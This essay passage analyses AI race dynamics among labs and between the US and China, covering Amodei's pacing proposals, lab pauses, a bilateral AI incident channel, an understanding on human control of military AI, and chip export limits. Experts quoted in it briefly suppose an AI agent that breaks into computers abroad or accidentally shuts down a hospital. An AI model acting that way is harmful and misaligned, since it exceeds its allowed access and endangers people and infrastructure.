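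Amodei argued in January that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, put more weight on moving carefully. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, while Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

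Mark Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic. The Indian broadcaster ETV Bharat reported that he implied AI companies did not need to slow down together, but also that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Unlike such a delay, a promise to admit evaluators need not slow a company down.

OpenAI also lost time by pausing, but neither company was keeping an agreement with its rivals. In Conitzer's terms, a company that expects its next step to harm it more than help it will stop even if its rivals continue. The pauses show that a laboratory will give up some of its lead when it fears an accident of its own. They are much weaker evidence that it would do so to reduce a danger that falls mostly on others.

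### What Washington and Beijing said and did

The United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI on 25 September, after President Xi's visit to Washington. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which agree on the substance but use different names for the technology, which the White House calls "super intelligence".

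President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Some Chinese commentators had already concluded that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, Asia Times (2026) reported in July. If each side sees an offer to cooperate as weakness, a government that believes in a decisive lead has another reason not to offer.

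Neither government gave up much by agreeing to the incident channel. The announcement left out when the channel would start, which incidents would count and what each side would disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested that the channel might cover an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country, or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents.

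Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but described no limits on military systems (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). In 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed on a narrower rule, that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

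The incident channel has almost no effect on which country is ahead, because a warning about a runaway AI agent helps both. The military understanding could have more. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI partly so that they can decide faster than an enemy, and waiting for a human could slow them down. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two countries have therefore cooperated most easily where their ranking is not at stake, as the theory predicts, though new negotiations often begin with easy subjects anyway.

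Chris McGuire, the former American official who estimated Huawei's output, thinks the relationship may not support much more than the September results. The United States is ahead, he said, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader in this position has the least room for caution.

In Shenzhen, Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, according to CNA. The American rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect the day the two presidents met, and China had threatened countermeasures. One analyst told CNA that the scandal over Nvidia chips had probably reduced the chance of talks on AI safety, because Beijing saw a fight inside the American government and did not know whom to talk to.

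Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe two priorities for a state that wants to win the race: avoid slowing itself down, and slow its competitors. Trump's resistance to new rules fits the first, and the limits on renting chips fit the second. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent defended the American lead as the best protection against dangerous Chinese models.

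A government that was sure a few months' lead would bring dominance would probably not have licensed the H200 sales. The administration may doubt that the lead is so valuable, or its members may disagree with each other about this. A week before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he was frustrated by the Commerce Department's delays in restricting exports of some Nvidia chips.
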